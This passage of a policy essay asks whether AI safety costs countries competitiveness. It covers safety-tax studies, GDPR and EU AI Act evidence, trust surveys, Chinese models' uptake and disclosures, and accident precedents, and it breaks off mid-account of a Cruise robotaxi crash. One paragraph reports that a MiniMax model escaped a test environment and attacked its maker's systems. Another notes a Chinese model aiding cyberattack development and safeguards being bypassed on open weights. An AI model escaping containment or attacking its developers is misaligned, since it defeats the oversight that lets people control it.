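Safety would also be a disadvantage if it made the product worse. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, which *SAVeR²* (2026) defines as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If performance stays the same or improves, the tax is zero.

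Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effect of safety training on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They further trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. One set of examples showed immediate refusals, and the other showed lengthy reasoning before the refusal. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so it needed little computing power.

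| Stage | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model to reason made it much more likely to give harmful answers. Training it to refuse harmful requests immediately removed almost all of those answers but left it worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training. The gentler method lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable with this way of training.

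A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on a science test after training on reasoned refusals that researchers had generated with another DeepSeek model. Perhaps a model loses less when the examples resemble its own way of reasoning. The evidence is weak, though, because the model's safety also improved less in this case.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly on a smaller model in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Training on immediate refusals cut the model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then had the model rewrite the same examples in its own words, kept the originals wherever the rewriting went wrong, and repeated the training from the start. This time accuracy was 48.7%, which recovered about three quarters of the loss, and the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. The method worked less well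 on other data. With one set of examples that had reduced accuracy less to begin with, it raised accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

Other researchers have found similar ways to limit how much safety training reduces a model's abilities. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a model generate its own safety examples. A very small model trained this way was safer than one trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, and it reasoned about as well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns language, and reports better alignment with only a marginal effect on general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

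These results are hard to apply to frontier models. Most of the experiments used small open models and brief training, while a large developer can combine safety training with other training over months and correct any damage. But the tests mostly measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. Keeping a capable agent from deceiving its users or escaping its makers' control is a different problem, and solving it could cost more.

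Some safety training makes models more useful, so developers would want to do it even if it weren't considered safety work. Krishnan describes much of it as "good old fashioned engineering" that gets a model to do what people ask and stops it from inventing facts or flattering them. Krishnan thinks DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are worse products than their models' abilities would suggest because Western companies put more work into this later stage of training.

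### What European privacy law did to apps and investment

Economists have better evidence about the effects of privacy laws than of AI laws. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and applies to any company that handles Europeans' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed.

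The new requirements are a plausible cause. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about 32% of the value they get from apps, not counting any gains from better privacy.

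But the GDPR reached so many companies that there was no clean group of unaffected apps to compare with, so other changes in 2018 may explain part of the fall. American developers with European users also had to comply, so the law could shrink the whole market without putting European developers far behind their rivals.

INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26% relative to American ones. The fall was about 30% for companies less than three years old and 31% for those that relied heavily on data. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

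*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same economists and a fourth, examined which investors had pulled back. EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to the United States, while those led by Europeans fell by 13%, a drop that could be due to chance. Americans joined European-led deals more often, which made up for some of the loss. Distant investors probably found it harder to judge whether a young company complied with an unfamiliar law.

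These percentages may exaggerate Europe's loss, because some of the money could have moved to the United States. If each side started with 100 deals and 10 moved from Europe to the United States, Europe would lose 10% of its deals, but its total relative to America's would fall by 18%, because it would have 90 deals to America's 110. The relative figure is arguably the right one for a contest between countries, but it is a weaker measure of how much investment the law destroyed. Both studies also stop in 2019, before companies and investors had much time to adjust to the rules.

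### The AI Act before its main duties apply

The European Commission estimates that complying with the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A start-up with one such system and a budget of €1 million would spend 2% to 4% of its budget on compliance. These estimates are forecasts, because the rules do not yet apply.

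The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives the current dates. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and most of the rest of the law since August 2026. The deadline is now December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other safety laws already cover.

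One reason for the postponement is that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one by October 2026. Without the others, a company has to work out for itself what the law requires, which was also a large part of the trouble with the GDPR. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) considers the amendment mostly cosmetic, since the EU gained time but kept demands that the paper considers excessive.

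Companies have withheld AI products from Europe, though generally because of laws that aren't about AI safety. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, mention Meta, Apple and Elon Musk's X among the companies that have complained. In 2024 Apple held back AI features for its phones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld a model that could handle images because it was unsure how regulators would apply privacy law to its training data. These delays deprive Europeans of useful products, but they are poor evidence of how much it costs to make AI safe.

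Tomić and Dragičević looked for signs of wider damage in 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They compared average yearly filings in core AI technologies in 2016–20 with those in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. European filings rose by 98% and American ones by 79%, which is some evidence that the prospect of the law alone had not halted research. The comparison can't be used to estimate compliance costs, because the EU adopted the law only in 2024 and many inventions in the 2021 filings must have been under way before the proposal.

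Their results for the GDPR depend on which patents they count. European filings in privacy technology grew by 23% after the law, compared with 47% for American ones. Among patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, which they treat as higher in quality, European filings grew by 71% and American ones by 44%. The law may have discouraged minor inventions while encouraging better ones, but the evidence for this is weak because the result reverses with the choice of patents.

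Stock prices show which companies investors expected to benefit. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a paper published by the International Monetary Fund, examined share returns around the proposal of April 2021. Companies with a larger EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns, especially if they had experience complying with earlier rules. So AI regulation can give some companies an advantage over others. But established companies may gain from a law that keeps newcomers out, and their shareholders' gains don't show that Europe as a whole becomes more competitive.

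### Rules that might pay for themselves

Abiri relies on Porter and van der Linde's argument, which economists call the Porter hypothesis and divide into two versions. In the weak version, well-designed rules lead companies to innovate. In the strong version, the innovations also save or earn more than the rules cost, so the companies are more competitive than they would have been without regulation.

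*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* raises the objection that companies would already be polluting less if they could make money by doing so. One answer is that each company may be waiting for another to try a new technology first, so it can learn from that company's mistakes, and a rule that makes them all switch ends the wait. Regulating early may also give a country's companies a head start in selling clean technology abroad, if other countries later want it.

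*The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed studies of the effects of environmental rules. It found good evidence that the rules spur innovation. Europe's carbon market, for example, raised low-carbon innovation by 30% among the companies it covered, compared with similar companies outside it. Some of this innovation came at the expense of other innovation, as when carmakers worked on electric and hybrid cars instead of combustion engines. The review found no empirical evidence that the innovation more than offsets the cost of complying with the rules.

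Environmental rules did impose costs on American manufacturers, but they were mostly small. In the largest American study, productivity fell by 4.8% at polluting factories in strictly regulated counties, almost all of it in the first year. Oil refineries around Los Angeles became less productive when the rules tightened but overtook refineries elsewhere a few years later. In 2005 American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4% of their revenue complying with environmental rules, and steelmakers and oil refiners spent about 1%.

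The fact that a loss is temporary is less reassuring in AI, because a developer with a six-month lead could lose it in the few years a refinery can take to recover. AI companies may also find it easier to relocate, since they don't need to be near a harbour or an ore deposit, although they do need chips, electricity and specialised staff. Most of the review's evidence on jobs compares American counties, and companies can move between counties more easily than between countries. AI companies could respond to a country's strict rules more like a factory that moves to the next county.

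The weak version seems more likely to carry over to AI. Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that meeting an environmental target usually costs less than people expected, because companies invent cheaper methods once they have to. Similarly, researchers working on the safety tax removed much of the loss in some experiments within a year. No law required this work, so it shows that effort can reduce the loss, but not that regulation is the best way to produce that effort. Selling safety technology abroad would also depend on other countries adopting similar standards, which the United States has so far resisted.

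### Cheap rules, costly rules and Europe's position

Safety rules seem to cost little when they apply only to the largest developers and let work continue. Examples include requirements to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, report incidents and test models during development. The cost estimates come mostly from people who support the rules, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only about a tenth of the cost of training. Governments can also pay for safety instead of requiring it. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose tax credits for safety research and for buyers of secure AI products. They say that companies now invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. Tax credits would not slow work on new models, but they would cost taxpayers money, and companies might relabel ordinary research to claim them.

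Mandatory approval before release is more burdensome because it delays products. Baidu, for example, had to wait six months to release its chatbot. Duties on everyone who uses AI can also be expensive, because small costs add up across many organisations and some will decide that AI isn't worth the trouble. The GDPR studies suggest that young companies suffer most, especially while the law's requirements are unclear. Exempting small companies and publishing the standards before the duties begin would help. Costly rules may still be worth having if they prevent enough harm, particularly in medicine or critical infrastructure.

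European companies had fallen behind at the AI frontier before the AI Act applied to anyone, and the Act's most demanding duties are still a year or more away. This timing doesn't fit well with the common claim that Europe proves regulation makes a region fall behind in AI. The GDPR came early enough to matter, but it also applied to American companies' European business.

Europe also had much less capital than the United States. Jia and colleagues report that venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of economic output in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. This is a serious handicap because a single frontier model can cost tens of billions of dollars to train.

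Tomić and Dragičević tried to separate the causes of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States by comparing spending in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. Fragmented capital markets, a smaller share of high-tech industry and lower public research funding each accounted for between a third and a half of the gap. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Regulation accounted for about 2%, with a margin of error that included zero. The gap was already 0.8% of output in 2005, and it did not widen faster after any of the three major EU laws they studied.

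The 2% figure doesn't settle how much AI rules matter, because it measures the effect of product market regulation in general on all research spending. A law about data or AI could matter much more to a software start-up than to a drug company. Regulation can also affect the supply of capital. If the GDPR drove away American investors, a calculation like this one might count part of the damage as a shortage of venture capital. European rules may have made that shortage worse, but Europe was short of capital long before it had rules for AI.

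## Whether safety wins users at home and customers abroad

Even inexpensive safety measures have to benefit a country in some way. Klaassen and McDonald expect the benefit to come from users who trust safe AI and so use it more. Surveys show that people who trust AI tend to use it more, but they provide much weaker evidence that safety increases trust. Abroad, Chinese models gained users quickly in 2025 and early 2026, while their makers published very few safety results.

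### Who trusts AI, and who uses it

The trust figures that Klaassen and McDonald cite, 72% for China and 32% for the United States, come from a survey of 33,194 people in 28 countries for Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025). The 32% is for the United States alone, though they apply it to Western democracies generally. Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* lists lower figures for several other Western countries: 29% for Germany and the Netherlands, 28% for Britain and 24% for Ireland. Trust was slightly higher in India, Nigeria and Thailand than in China, so the divide seems to have more to do with national income than with democracy.

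*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found a similar divide. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.0 in China and 3.8 in the United States.

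The Chinese sample was more urban than the country's population, 76% of it had a university degree, and 10% was over 65, compared with 17% of the population. Young and educated people tend to trust AI more, so the survey probably overstates Chinese trust. But the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remained when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education.

For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), Edelman polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. American trust was still 32%, but Chinese trust was now 87%, 15 points higher than in the earlier poll. That difference is too large to be sampling error, so either Chinese opinion had moved quickly or the two polls reached different kinds of people. Trust in technology companies was diverging too. It fell by 3 points worldwide going into 2026 but rose in China and a few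 other countries, according to Jones's *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (2026).

The table compares trust with use at work. The late 2024 figures come from Gillespie and colleagues, and the October 2025 figures come from Edelman.

| Country | Average trust, 1 to 7 (late 2024) | Employees who use AI at work at all (late 2024) | People who trust AI (October 2025) | Employees who use AI at work weekly (October 2025) |
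|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.0 | 93% | 87% | 60% |
| Brazil | 4.4 | 85% | 67% | 61% |
| Germany | 3.5 | 50% | 39% | 38% |
| Britain | 3.9 | 60% | 36% | 37% |
| United States | 3.8 | 66% | 32% | 37% |

China and Brazil are well ahead of Germany, Britain and the United States in both trust and use of AI. Within each group, though, use varies little with trust. Trust is 20 points higher in China than in Brazil, but weekly use is the same, and Germans, Britons and Americans use AI about equally often despite their different levels of trust. Many things besides trust could explain the gap between the two groups. For example, half the people in emerging economies had some training in AI, compared with a third in advanced ones. All of these figures are self-reported, and the newest are more than a year old.

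### More use with less trust

Following the same countries over time is a better test. Gillespie and colleagues' research program included an earlier survey with similar questions in 17 of the countries, done in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Two years later, the share of employees who used AI at work had risen in all 17, from 54% to 67% on average. Willingness to rely on AI had fallen in 15 and risen in none. In the United States, use rose from 37% to 66%, the largest increase of the 17, while trust fell from 4.2 to 3.9 (counting only the kinds of AI both surveys covered).

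Use didn't grow faster where trust held up, either. Across the 17 countries, the correlation between the change in trust and the change in use was about zero. Some of the falls in trust were small, and in China and India nearly everyone in the survey already used AI, which left little room for growth. American use might have grown even more if trust hadn't fallen. But during these two years, the arrival of a free and useful product evidently mattered much more than trust.

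Using AI may also lead people to trust it. Edelman compared people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas with people who had noticed no effect. In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, those who said it had helped were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust it. Some of them may have already trusted AI and been more inclined to see a benefit. But if experience does create trust, a government could get useful systems to people first and expect trust to follow, which reverses Klaassen and McDonald's order.

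People who rarely or never use AI give very different reasons in different surveys. Edelman asked people who used it less than once a month, either at work or at home. In the United States, 70% gave a reason related to trust, and 55% said they had no interest, need or opportunity. The 70% included people who worried about how companies use their data, as well as people who distrusted AI itself.

Gillespie and colleagues asked only the employees who never used AI at work why they didn't. Of these, 58% said that the tools were unhelpful or that their job didn't require them. Just 12% said they didn't trust the tools, although the figure was between 15% and 20% in several rich countries, including the United States. This suggests that employers who want staff to use AI more should usually look for better uses before trying to reassure them.

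Some of the hesitation comes from employers. Another 14% of those employees said their employer didn't allow or hadn't approved the tools, and 6% of all employees said their organization had banned generative AI. Companies may be more careful with agents. In the Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of agents, slightly more than the share with a mature way of governing them. Good governance may enable companies to use agents, but the companies using agents may not be the ones that govern them well.

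Employees often use AI without permission. Among those who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools, and almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. Over half said that AI had caused them to make mistakes. Individual employees may therefore use AI even when their employer is too cautious to reorganize its work around it.

Trust could matter more as agents spread, because a person can check a chatbot's draft before sending it, but an agent may move money before anyone checks. In Edelman's poll, 67% of people who trusted AI said they would soon be comfortable letting it manage their finances, compared with 11% of those who distrusted it. The gap was about as wide for managing health care and making major purchases. People don't always do what they tell pollsters, but these gaps are much larger than those in the use of today's tools.

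### What people's trust depends on

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if its operators took steps such as monitoring its accuracy or letting a human overrule it. The most popular measure was a right to keep one's data out of the system (86%), and the least popular was a check by an independent third party (74%). KPMG, which earns much of its revenue from audits, helped fund the study, but the university team ran it independently and the results do little to promote auditing.

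People can say that a safeguard might increase their trust without having to pay for it, so their answers don't show whether they would pay for a safer system. A more convincing test would offer people two equally capable systems, charge more for the one with a safety certificate, and count how many chose it.

Gillespie and colleagues also estimated how strongly different beliefs predict trust in AI. Confidence in institutions had the largest weight, 0.62. This measure combined the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in the organizations that develop and use it. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11, and worry about its risks only −0.08. They warn that such figures don't show causation.

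The first number is weaker evidence for regulation than it seems, because 83% of people knew of no law or policy that applied to AI in their country and could hardly have judged whether those laws were any good. More likely they were expressing a general faith in government and business, which is already close to trusting the AI that governments and businesses use. The EU's adoption of the AI Act in 2024 did not reassure Germans, and the share who thought the existing rules adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% that year. Most of the Act's duties had yet to apply, so this is little evidence of what enforcing it might do.

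The tiny weight on risk weakens the case that safer systems will win users by calming their fears. People in Japan and China worried equally little about AI's risks, and less than people in any of the other 45 countries. Yet only 51% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 93% in China. A more obvious difference between the two countries is training in AI, which 64% of the Chinese sample had but only 21% of the Japanese sample. Even among AI users who rejected its growing use, only 18% told Edelman that they had had a very bad experience with it.

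Expectations about who will gain from AI fit the national differences better. Edelman asked whether "people like me" would be left behind by generative AI. In the United States, 65% of the poorest quarter and 47% of the richest quarter expected to be. In China, 36% of the poorest quarter did, so rich Americans were more pessimistic than poor Chinese people. This supports Klaassen and McDonald's explanation that Chinese people trust AI because earlier technologies improved their lives, but it doesn't prove it, since people who trust AI for other reasons would also expect to benefit from it.

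Published safety tests are an unlikely source of Chinese trust, since so few exist. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, analyzed 857 releases from nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.AI). Only 31 models had a published safety result, and only nine of those had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

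The companies averaged 95 releases each, so many of the models must have been minor versions, and the share for flagship models may be higher. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models but mostly withheld their names from its results. Private or anonymous tests may help developers fix problems, but customers can't use them to choose the safer product. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities began building a national safety benchmark in July. It could help customers choose if the scores are published with the models' names.

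### Chinese models abroad

Foreign developers took up Chinese open-weight models during the same years. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads up to August 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, while American models made up 15.8%. In September, 63% of the site's new fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose, started from a Chinese model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford brief behind these figures, suggests that such wide adoption could change which countries depend on whose technology. It also urges governments to find out how people use the models, which download counts don't show.

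On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models grew from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to nearly 30% within a few months in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. The headline's "global usage" is misleading, because the figures leave out the many people who use ChatGPT directly and the companies that buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most buyers do.

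Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog and so a weaker source, puts Chinese providers' combined share above 45% in the second quarter of 2026. It credits free trials, the ability to handle long documents, and prices three to ten times lower than those of leading American models. The most popular model, from the phone maker Xiaomi, ranked only tenth in ability. Many customers on this platform therefore gave up some capability to save money, and they are unlikely to have paid extra for safety.

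If Chinese models handle 45% of requests at between a tenth and a third of their rivals' prices, they earn only 8% to 21% of what customers spend. Companies that download an open-weight model and run it themselves may pay its developer nothing. China can still benefit in other ways. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, where China is already strong.

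American tests suggest that some of these models have serious weaknesses. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. But it appeared harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. A US agency might be inclined to find fault with Chinese products, so this praise is more believable. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Buyers mostly reward the safety that protects them, so they may care more about GLM-5.2's relative resistance to hijacking than about the help it could give to hackers elsewhere.

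Governments can refuse a product on the public's behalf. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and within days Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems. These decisions mainly concerned data and security rather than the model's answers. They didn't stop Chinese models from gaining users on OpenRouter over the following months. A company can avoid sending data to China by running an open-weight model on its own servers, so blocking an app does little to keep the model out. Bans probably matter more for government contracts and for firms that supply governments, and OpenRouter's figures would barely show that effect.

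Foreign trust in a country's regulators doesn't seem to decide who sells AI either. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If this kind of trust were enough, Europe would be well ahead in AI exports. Europe may have too few products for its reputation to help. That reputation also belongs more to its governments than to its companies. Mistral, Europe's top AI company, came last among the leading developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

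Exporters from any country also have to overcome a preference for domestic companies. Edelman (2026) found that people in Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain trusted their own country's companies 25 to 31 points more than foreign ones. The gap was 11 points in Mexico and 7 in Brazil. The question was about companies in general, but the results suggest that a foreign AI company would gain most from proof of safety in rich countries, and that Chinese companies may need it less in poorer ones.

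### Why Chinese companies became more careful

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers began to publish more about their models and restrict access to more of their capabilities. Tencent's system card, the outside test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's limits on hacking all came within a short time. Thorbecke adds that Alibaba announced new safeguards for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

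Chinese AI companies took further security measures around the start of December, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek published a risk policy with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had found ways to escape a closed test environment and attack the company's systems.

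Customers may have helped persuade Chinese AI companies to become more careful, but Thorbecke emphasizes pressure from Beijing and alarm abroad about runaway AI. A government framework published in September added loss of control to its list of risks. Thorbecke also thinks the Communist Party has its own reasons to prevent any machine from threatening its power. These explanations fit the timing better than foreign demand does, because Chinese models had gained many of their foreign users before this change.

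The market could still reward safety more in future. Customers couldn't compare Chinese models on safety when almost none had published results, but they can start to if reports like Tencent's become normal. The new limits on hacking ability will also show whether safety drives users away from these companies. Security researchers have legitimate uses for a model that can find weaknesses in software, and some may move to a competitor that still allows this.

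### Anthropic and Singapore

Anthropic is the best-known company to combine a reputation for safety with commercial success. The Future of Life Institute gave it the highest overall grade in summer 2026 and placed it first in five of six areas. Karpf, while criticizing the company, wrote that it was winning the commercial race.

This example is hard to interpret because Anthropic also sells some of the most capable models. A firm that buys Claude because it writes good software would probably buy it whatever its safety grade. Safety could have contributed indirectly if, as Amodei says, it attracted talented people who then built better models. But commercial success also pays for safety research, so even a close match between grades and sales wouldn't show which caused the other.

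The other grades don't match commercial success closely. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral all received failing grades, yet DeepSeek's models were among those that drove the growth in Chinese use. One could learn more from companies whose safety changed, such as Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest index, and xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh. If customers reward safety, Meta should have gained on xAI since then, after accounting for the models each released and their prices. Two companies would be too few to settle the matter, and the index measures safety practices and openness rather than how often a company's models cause harm.

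Singapore's government has tried something similar, promoting the city since 2022 as a home for trusted AI, partly through AI Verify, a voluntary set of tools for testing AI systems. Singapore looks unusual for a rich country in Gillespie and colleagues' survey. Trust averaged 4.3, compared with 3.8 in the United States, and 77% of employees used AI at work, the highest share among the advanced economies that the survey compared over time.

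But Singapore was already first among those economies in late 2022, when 67% of employees used AI and AI Verify was only a few months old. Trust then slipped slightly while use rose, as in most other countries. Norway and Switzerland also had relatively high trust and high use. In all three countries, 42% to 45% of people had some training in AI, compared with 28% in the United States, and people were more satisfied with existing safeguards than Americans were. Singapore's success at home may therefore owe more to its schools, employers and well-regarded government than to its testing tools. Surveys of its own residents can't show whether a reputation for trusted AI also wins it foreign customers.

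## What accidents have done to industries and countries

Customers who rarely pay extra for safety may still stop buying from a company, or a whole country, after an accident. If they then bought from a safer country, safety would give that country an advantage even though it had attracted few customers before the accident. Nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars have all had accidents serious enough to test this, and AI companies had their first series of widely reported accidents in 2026.

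### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on nearby residents' health. Even so, American utilities cancelled 51 reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the national regulator approved no new ones until 2012.

The Three Mile Island accident was only part of the reason American utilities stopped ordering reactors. They had already cancelled about 40 before it, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising. They also finished many of the reactors they had begun, so American nuclear output more than doubled during the 1980s. The lasting damage was to the industry's ability to build new reactors. Two completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 together cost more than $30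 billion, over twice the original estimate.

France expanded nuclear power instead, raising its share of the country's electricity from about a quarter in 1980 to three quarters in 1990. But the government had chosen this course in 1974, after the oil crisis, and most of the reactors descended from an American design. France pulled ahead because it kept building, not because anyone had judged its reactors to be safer.

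The American nuclear plants that stayed open improved. Their owners set up an institute in 1979 to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one could ruin them all. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Mergers and competition in electricity markets probably contributed, but plants with fewer faults also shut down less often, so safety and output rose together.

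The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, led to the end of nuclear power in Italy. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed its last two reactors in 1990. The Chernobyl reactor had an unstable design and lacked the strong containment building usual in the West, so its failure was weak evidence about the safety of most Western plants. Meanwhile, the Soviet authorities put Chernobyl's three other reactors back into service, and the last of them ran until December 2000. The Soviet nuclear program shrank too, but the Soviet economy also collapsed, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the accident. By the 2020s Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, was the world's leading exporter of reactors.

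In March 2011, a tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The country had 54 reactors, which produced more than a quarter of its electricity, and by May 2012 none was running. Utilities permanently closed 21 and had restarted only 14 by the end of 2025. Germany, which had no comparable risk of tsunamis, shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in April 2023. An earlier German government had already planned to phase out nuclear power, and the accident ended Angela Merkel's recent attempt to delay the phase-out.

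China stopped approving new reactors after Fukushima but started again in 2012. It had 13 working reactors at the time of the accident and more than 55 by 2025. World nuclear output fell by about a tenth between 2010 and 2012 and did not reach a new record until 2024.

These cases are evidence against treating safety as a purely national advantage. Germany and Italy lost reactors because of accidents elsewhere, and their own safety records did little to protect them. Jackson expects AI accidents to spread between countries through shared systems and infrastructure, but nuclear accidents also harmed industries abroad through public opinion, without any technical connection. The countries that gained ground had governments willing to keep building, and they included the country responsible for the worst accident.

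### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a better example of a safer rival gaining from an accident. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor, which wrongly showed that the nose was too high, and repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed two days later, after most other countries. The American grounding lasted 20 months. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023, though poor relations with the United States may have prolonged the delay.

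Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX grounding at about $20 billion, mainly for compensation to airlines and extra production expenses. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, and much of that money also went to airlines. Airliner deliveries by Boeing and its European rival, Airbus, show how the grounding affected their competition.

| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's share of the two |
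|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

In 2019 Boeing delivered 426 fewer planes than the year before, but Airbus delivered only 63 more. Airbus already had years of orders to fill and could not build planes much faster, so no competitor made up most of Boeing's lost deliveries that year. The pandemic then cut deliveries for both companies. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's production. A strike that autumn reduced it further.

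In 2025, seven years after the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing still delivered fewer jets than Airbus, but it won more net orders for the first time since 2018. An airline that wants many jets quickly has only two main suppliers, so it can hardly avoid Boeing indefinitely.

The crashes also made American safety certification less valuable abroad. Foreign regulators had usually accepted the FAA's judgment of American planes. After learning how much of the certification work the FAA had left to Boeing's own employees, European officials insisted on doing more of their own checks before they let the MAX return. Other American manufacturers may face the same suspicion. This seems relevant to the White House accord on AI, under which companies choose and pay their own auditors.

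Air travel as a whole didn't suffer as nuclear power did. Investigators could identify the software responsible, and regulators knew which planes had it, so other planes kept flying. Airlines that needed replacements could also buy a similar plane from Airbus. But Italy and Germany closed reactors that didn't share the faults of Chernobyl or Fukushima, because many voters objected to nuclear power itself rather than to a particular design.

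### Cruise, Waymo and Xiaomi

Of the two main American robotaxi companies, only Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its permits in October 2023. On the evening of October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

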